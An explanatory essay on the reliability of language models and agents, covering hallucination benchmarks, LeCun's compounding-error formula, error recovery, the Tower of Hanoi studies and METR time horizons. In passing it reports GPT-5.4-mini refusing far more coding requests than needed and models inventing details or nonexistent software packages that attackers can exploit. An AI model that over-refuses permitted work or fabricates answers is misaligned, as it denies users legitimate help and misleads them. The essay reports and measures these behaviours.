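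A model that can look things up can correctly answer some of the questions it would otherwise refuse. Kalai and Vempala think a database of facts would help even if developers built it only from the training data, because a model may fail to recall something in that data. A search engine can also supply facts that the training data lacked. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark (2025) tests recall and search separately. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions and 55% fewer on the search questions. Its overall score was still only 68.8%, the highest of the 15 models listed.

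Kalai and colleagues point out that models are still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing. Models also sometimes add details that are not in a document they were given, even when the user has told them to use only that document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, because the model could check its answer against the document.

Both remedies work only if a model can tell when it lacks an answer, which can in principle be easier than knowing the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

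In mid-2026 a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a test by the company Artificial Analysis. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. A low rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

### Wrong answers in 2026

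That test, AA-Omniscience, measures how much models know and how often they make things up. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

When Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In spring 2026, the company reported a highest accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. By October, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported 68% and 4%, although the company had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.

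Different models set those two October records. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered another 10%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, since its main score was not among the top three. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score, 54. It got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable.

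Which of the two is better depends on what an error costs. Fable wins if wrong answers cost nothing, and Carbon wins by 54 to 46 if they cost one point. If they cost three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero, which is what a model would get for declining everything. (These last figures assume that neither model would change its behaviour if it knew the cost.)

Models are also more reliable on subjects that people write about often, and they seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The open models tested in *PhantomBench* did much worse on invented terms, which nobody had written about. They made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented term meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. So the models could often detect that something was invented, but they were less likely to point this out when asked a question worded as if it existed.

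Models also write code that relies on software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 requests each and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best models had made almost no progress.

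GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the requests, far more than it needed to. This gave it the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, but it also had the highest share of invented packages among those it named, 5.02%. It therefore seems to have often refused the wrong requests. Invented packages should also be one of the easiest errors to prevent, because a program can check whether a package name exists before anyone sees the code.

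### What remains unavoidable

No improvement in language models will let them know every fact. Some people's birthdays are not in any record that a model can reach, and a model forced to guess them would be wrong 364 times out of 365. This limit is permanent unless someone supplies the dates. But the rate at which models state falsehoods has fallen quickly on AA-Omniscience, and neither theorem sets a minimum rate for a model that may decline to answer.

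A model whose confidence is perfectly accurate will still sometimes be wrong if it answers whenever it is more than 75% sure. One in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence will be false. Raising the threshold prevents more of these errors but also withholds more correct answers. To never be wrong, the model would have to decline every question whose answer it could doubt, and its users would then have to look up many things it could probably have told them.

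## The argument that errors must accumulate

In a long proof, a computer program or an agent's task, one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas a false birthday spoils only the answer that contains it. Even a small chance of error at each step might therefore make long work hopeless. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known version of this argument while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

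### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers occupy a small part of the tree. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the model out of that part. If errors are independent and the model never finds its way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

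P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he presented the formula again at New York University in September 2025 and added the words "assuming independence of errors". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) shows that he still thought in April 2026 that large language models were not the future of AI.

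LeCun would replace them with systems that plan using a *world model*, a learned model of how the world changes in response to actions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, objects that a world model makes errors too, and that these also build up as it predicts further ahead. If the formula dooms language models, it also dooms LeCun's alternative, unless that alternative takes fewer steps or corrects itself. (LeCun's design might take fewer steps, because it plans at a coarse level before filling in the details.)

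### The price of length

Under this formula, an answer of about 0.69/e tokens is as likely to be right as wrong. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), an essay on a Stanford University website, gives this length as about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%.

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of answer a model can give at the same success rate. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a supporter of LeCun's view who finds this discouraging, since halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but "merely doubles" the length of a coherent answer. But each further halving doubles the length again, so ten halvings allow an answer about 1,000 times as long.

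Even on its own terms, the formula means only that a longer task requires a lower e for the same reliability. It would set a maximum length only if e could not fall below some minimum, and nothing in the formula implies that. Some tasks do have a minimum e for other reasons. A person who must call 20 coin tosses correctly in a row has about a one in a million chance, because they lack the information needed to predict each toss.

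The required error rate per token also depends heavily on how reliable the answer has to be. For a 1,000-token answer, a 50% chance of success requires no more than about one error in 1,400 tokens, while a 99% chance requires no more than about one in 100,000.

### Multiplication in 2023

LeCun's slide cited *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested the GPT models of the time on three tasks that chain many small steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the intermediate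 steps. Inherited errors, in which the model did a step correctly but started from a wrong number, usually outnumbered new ones.

These scores allow a rough test of LeCun's formula. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications. If GPT-4's 59% accuracy resulted only from uncorrected errors in those nine steps, its error rate was about 5.7% per step. Four-digit numbers take 16 steps, so at that rate the formula predicts 39% accuracy. GPT-4 scored 4%, so its accuracy fell much faster than a constant error rate would explain.

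With the same 5.7% error rate per step, a model would get a product of two 20-digit numbers right about once in 15 billion attempts. Four of the models that Mohsenvand tested in October 2026 got all 20 such products right. Even if their true success rate was only 86%, about the lowest that fits this result, they made uncorrected errors on only about 0.04% of the 400 steps. The error rate had fallen more than a hundredfold in three and a half years. Dziri and colleagues had suggested that transformers might be inherently limited at such tasks "out-of-the-box". Their measurements were sound, but far better models have since replaced the ones they tested.

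### Errors that cluster

In a 2024 interview recounted by Sawtell-Rickson, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. If errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula underestimates the average success rate. Suppose a model never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, so that its average error rate is 1%. Over 100 steps it succeeds 57% of the time, rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Over 1,000 steps it still succeeds 50% of the time, because it always finishes the easy half, though its success rate on the other half is close to zero.

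Exponential decay doesn't require errors to be independent, however. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that if the hazard rate, the chance that a still-acceptable answer goes wrong at the next step, never drops below some fixed positive level, then the chance of a fully acceptable answer shrinks at least exponentially with its length. The proof allows small errors to make later ones more likely, and it can count a paraphrase as correct. But it also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and this assumption matters much more than independence.

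### Getting back on track

Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has some chance c of putting itself right at each step. The probability s of being on track after n steps then follows

s(n) = (1 − e) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

which does not fall to zero. It levels off at c/(c + e). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the model is on track 91% of the time, however long the task.

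One of Dziri and colleagues' own theorems includes recovery and contains the same limit. They dismissed it because they thought a model could recover only by luck, stumbling on the right number after starting from a wrong one. This is reasonable for a model that works straight through a calculation without looking back, but a model that rereads its work has a better chance of recovering than luck would give it.

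Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length and checking whether LeCun's formula or the version with recovery fits better. If the version with recovery does, he argues, LeCun's algebra is still correct but describes a different system from the ones people use. His essay reports no data.

The supporter quoted on LessWrong gives an example of the drift that Mohsin and colleagues describe. Someone asks a chatbot to analyse a chess game, and it writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, and the model carries on as if the queen were gone. He thought the cure would be a collection of model mistakes with corrections, many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning, however, exposes a model to its own mistakes without anyone having to collect them. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how errors accumulate in older models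 and found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, largely fails to capture this.

A reply under the LessWrong post points out that models reasoning in writing sometimes give a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error does not always rise as the text gets longer. In a small experiment, Sawtell-Rickson gave a Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model wrote next that this was not true and that he ran Facebook, but in other attempts it continued with the falsehood.

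Larger studies of agents give mixed results. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and office software, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without help, often within a few steps. In one case an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed on the next step and went back to the airline's site. On one set of web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from only 66 of 201 errors, or 33%. Agents that recovered from every error completed 60% of their tasks, compared with about 20% for those that recovered from some or none.

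*SecondChance* (2026) is more discouraging. It sets a stricter standard, under which correcting an error is not enough for a complete recovery. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely 16% of the time unaided and 27% of the time when given a plan. Some errors in the test provably cannot be fixed, and LeCun's assumption holds for those. For example, an agent that has sent an email to the wrong person cannot unsend it by reasoning.

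Recovery also depends on noticing the error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four small open models rarely noticed mistakes in their own reasoning, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the mistake was. Training to reason at length seems to help. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models with such training recovered two to three times as often as models without it on tasks that reward step-by-step work, though they still recovered only 23% of the time on one set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the models without it recovered more often.

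Even a recovery rate well below 100% can make a large difference, particularly if a verifier finds the errors. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 was 17 million lines long. A writer who never corrected errors would have needed an error rate below one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of producing it. Majumdar's theory also allows for a verifier that returns the text to a correct state, which slows the decay. He expects this to work well for code, where a checker can catch most errors close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, where nobody can judge the first half without the second. This seems plausible, but his measurements of how tokens depend on one another cover only 32 tokens of each text, too few to show how far an error spreads through a whole program or poem.

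### Do all the steps matter?

The formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5–10% of tokens, which they call key tokens, carry most of the risk. These include factual claims, logical connectives and words that refer back to something much earlier. The other tokens mostly follow from grammar and the nearby text. Their two-rate model is

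P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest.

Even if the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length when those tokens make up a constant share of the text. If one token in ten is key, an answer ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens. The decay slows only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. The table shows the size of this effect when each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong and the other tokens are always right.

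| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One in ten | 90% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Ten for every tenfold increase in length | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| One in ten, up to a maximum of 50 | 90% | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows in one of the last three ways, reasoning that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. But they also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, which would put their model in the second row. Much of their evidence concerns how little of a long input a language model needs to answer questions about it, not how often it errs when writing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the three quantities in their formula together. The formula is useful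 for showing what researchers would need to measure, but it does not establish that long answers are reliable.

Studies of agents give better evidence that some mistakes do not matter. In one *SecondChance* environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place. Duan and colleagues' agents also completed about a fifth of the tasks in which they never recovered from an error. LeCun could reply that such mistakes never took the agent outside the set of correct answers and so should not count towards e. That is true by his definition, but then nobody can work out e by counting visible mistakes.

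### All possible failures, or those of one job

In a later paper, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) reexamine five studies often cited as evidence of steep decay. They argue that in each one success falls with something other than the number of tokens. In *Faith and Fate* it falls with the size of the calculation. In the BABILong test it falls with the number of facts a model must combine, and most models handled single-fact questions well in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. In a test on whole novels, GPT-4o judged 60% of paired claims correctly when a single sentence settled the matter and 42% when the answer depended on the whole book, but the study did not report results by length. The other two are METR's work, which measures tasks by the time people need, and a theoretical study in which accuracy collapses once a question demands more information than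 a model can handle in one pass.

This is a fair correction to anyone who blames length alone. But longer tasks usually do involve more facts and more decisions, and Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when they do.

Their more practical idea is to separate two goals: handling every way a language model could fail, and handling the failures of one bounded job. They show that no finite list of fixes can achieve the first if new kinds of failure keep appearing that the existing fixes do not cover, which, as they recognise, is true almost by definition. A bounded job, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, has fixed kinds of input, tools and standards. They argue that the same failures recur in such a job, so developers can deal with them one kind at a time. For example, a model that can run code no longer needs to do arithmetic itself, and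 a program that blocks any token that would break the required format prevents all format errors.

By one estimate, a job with C kinds of failure and an error rate of h per hard decision needs about C^(1 − ε/h) fixes to bring that rate down to ε. With 17 kinds of failure, the number in one survey of 83 models, cutting the rate from 10% to 2% would take about ten fixes. The estimate assumes that a few kinds of failure cause most of the errors, which the surveys support, and that each job has a limited number of kinds of failure, which nobody has measured directly.

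The 2% is the error rate for each decision, not for the whole job. If a contract review involves 100 hard decisions and mistakes cannot be corrected, a 2% error rate gives a 13% chance of getting them all right. This is LeCun's formula with decisions in place of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge the difference between per-decision and whole-job error rates, and say their approach is untested on agents and other long-running work.

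### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a good test of long, exact work because its rules are simple and the number of moves grows quickly. A player starts with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the second peg, moves the largest to the third, and moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023.

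In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the study that Sikka and Sikka cite, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others to compare versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that reasoned at length with versions that did not. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They gradually increased the size of each puzzle, tried each size 25 times, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any valid solution counted, not only the shortest.

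Models that reasoned at length did no better than models that didn't on small puzzles and did better on medium ones, but on large puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, and the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight, which takes 255 moves. Near that point the models reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help.

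LeCun's formula does not explain this pattern. With a constant error rate per move, a model that solved five disks 97% of the time would solve eight disks about 78% of the time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve, although the individual moves are no harder. It failed within a few moves on a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few large examples of that puzzle in training.

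*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected to the study's design. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes deliberately stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves and wrote that the answer would be too long. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. He conceded that the collapse came well before that limit, so the limit cannot explain it.

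Lawsen's most interesting test asked models for a short Lua program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple team had tested, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, as did three other models. Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures, and the models may have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. His result shows that the models knew the method, which is compatible with Apple's finding that they could not reliably carry it out themselves.

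For someone who needs the puzzle solved, the program is the better answer, and it also largely avoids the accumulation of errors that LeCun's formula predicts. A list of moves for 15 disks has 32,767 entries, any of which could be wrong. The program is a few lines long, and the same lines work for 20 disks, which take over a million moves.

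## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

LeCun's formula predicts that an agent's success rate falls exponentially as its tasks get longer. Researchers can test this by giving agents many tasks of different lengths and recording how often they succeed. METR has collected the best-known data of this kind, which it reports as time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers first find out how long each task takes people. They hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ask them to finish as quickly as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. (They use the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts.) An agent then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a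 success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β is almost exactly 1.

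A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. What it means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

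An agent with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so many of its errors were correlated across attempts at the same task.

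### From one hour to 27

In early 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. The table gives the results for four leading models of 2025. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts at random.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
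| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's results on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. (The same update added tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).)

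The 2025 paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. At that rate it grows a little over threefold in a year, and at the recent rate it grows tenfold. An increase from one hour to 27 between March 2025 and November 2026 is one doubling every 4.2 months, but this is only approximate because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

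### How precise are the horizons?

Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of long tasks. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last one.

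In March METR (2026) published a test of how much its own choices affected the results. It estimated that the time a person takes on a single attempt falls within a factor of three of a task's true length 80% of the time, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

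Opus 4.6's horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12 if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes and had done equally well on longer ones. METR's curve gives very easy tasks almost no chance of failure, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, varied how METR handles human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

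The meaning of a doubling in time horizon is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model could therefore need far less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Extrapolating the trend is riskier still. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the data, and they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

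### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each one is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might do it much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

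Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

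The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that its own researchers gave them, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once.

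According to a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

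These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's internal work at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. It puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Based on benchmarks, Naam would expect these horizons to be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

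Naam is right that nobody should read METR's number as the length of job an AI can be given. His ratios are less certain, because the benchmark figures in them are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. Part of the gap also comes from whose working speed is used to measure the length of a task. Naam notes that, by one estimate, an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's times assume the speed of its own researchers, that difference could explain most of the gap at a 50% success rate, though not at 80%.

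### A half-life for agents

LeCun's formula concerns the shape of the decline, and for that the exact horizon matters less than how success at one length compares with success at another. The philosopher Toby Ord took this up in May 2025. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute of work, is constant. (He counted minutes by how long a person would need.) Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

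S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and Ord drew a similar conclusion. This pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

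A constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It implied that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is within the margin of error. It fitted the human data less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the measured rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data might combine people of different ability.

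### A hazard that declines

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale, λ, stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. With k = 0.6, the hazard after ten hours is about 40% of what it was after one.

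Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He put the typical k for models at about 0.6.

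Better models had a much longer scale but much the same shape. Hamilton found no correlation between a model's size and k. In its March check, METR predicted results on held-out tasks better with a single steepness for all models than with a separate estimate for each. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on all but one of 12 measures. Progress so far has therefore mostly stretched the curve, which lengthens the horizon at every success rate by about the same factor.

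OpenAI's internal figures provide a rough check because they come from entirely different tasks. Under a constant hazard, a success rate of 46% at two to four hours should fall to about 21% when the tasks are twice as long. OpenAI measured 35%, which implies a k of about 0.44, and the March figures imply about 0.47. A curve with a k of 0.44 puts OpenAI's 80% horizon for October at around ten minutes, fairly close to Naam's 16. Between March and October, success rose as if every task had become about a quarter as long. That is one doubling every three and a half months, about the same pace as METR's. However, two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

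### What a 27-hour horizon implies at 99%

Most work needs a success rate higher than 50%. On a Weibull curve, the horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k). For p = 99%, ln p / ln 0.5 is 0.0145. If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and a 50% horizon of 27 hours gives a 99% horizon of 27 hours × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. If k is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is about 84 seconds. The table gives horizons for other success rates and adds a curve with the human value of k.

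| Curve with a 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes | 84 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 76 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 second | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a declining hazard therefore raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones, compared with a constant hazard. When k is lower, more of the failures come early, so a task has to be much shorter before an agent can complete it dependably.

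These figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord warned that METR's own log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. If that ratio holds at 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 28 minutes instead of 84 seconds. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models and each fitted better on seven, so the data do not show which fits better overall. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

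The human data give another reason not to take the Weibull literally at very high success rates. The people in METR's data had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. With a k of 0.37, their 99% horizon would be about a twentieth of a second, which is absurd for professional engineers. METR reports that its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and such failures on short tasks lower the estimate of k.

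METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. By the same arithmetic, one would have to check 30,000 cheques to confirm an error rate below one in 10,000. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

Published 80% horizons can also be inaccurate. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord expected the model to have a human-like k and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit gave it an ordinary one. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve too flat and the 80% horizons generally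 too short, which may explain part of the puzzle.

None of these curves sets a permanent limit. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under a constant hazard, or in about three years under a Weibull with k = 0.6. Both assumptions are very uncertain, because METR's trend describes tidy software tasks and nobody has measured a 99% horizon for any task.

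### Easy tasks, hard tasks

METR compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. It doesn't record when an agent goes wrong and calculate the hazard from that. The declining hazard is therefore not necessarily a sign that models "get better over time" within a task, which is how Hamilton read it.

Suppose that an agent never becomes more or less careful. On half its tasks, the easy ones, it fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. On the other half it fails at a rate of 1 per hour. Its overall success rate at t hours is

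S(t) = ½ × e^(−0.1t) + ½ × e^(−t)

The success rate at one hour is 64%. If the average hazard stayed at its first-hour level, the success rate at eight hours would be 0.64⁸, or about 3%. It is actually 22%, because by then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and almost every surviving attempt is on an easy one, where the hazard is only 0.1. The average hazard has fallen even though the hazard on each task has stayed constant.

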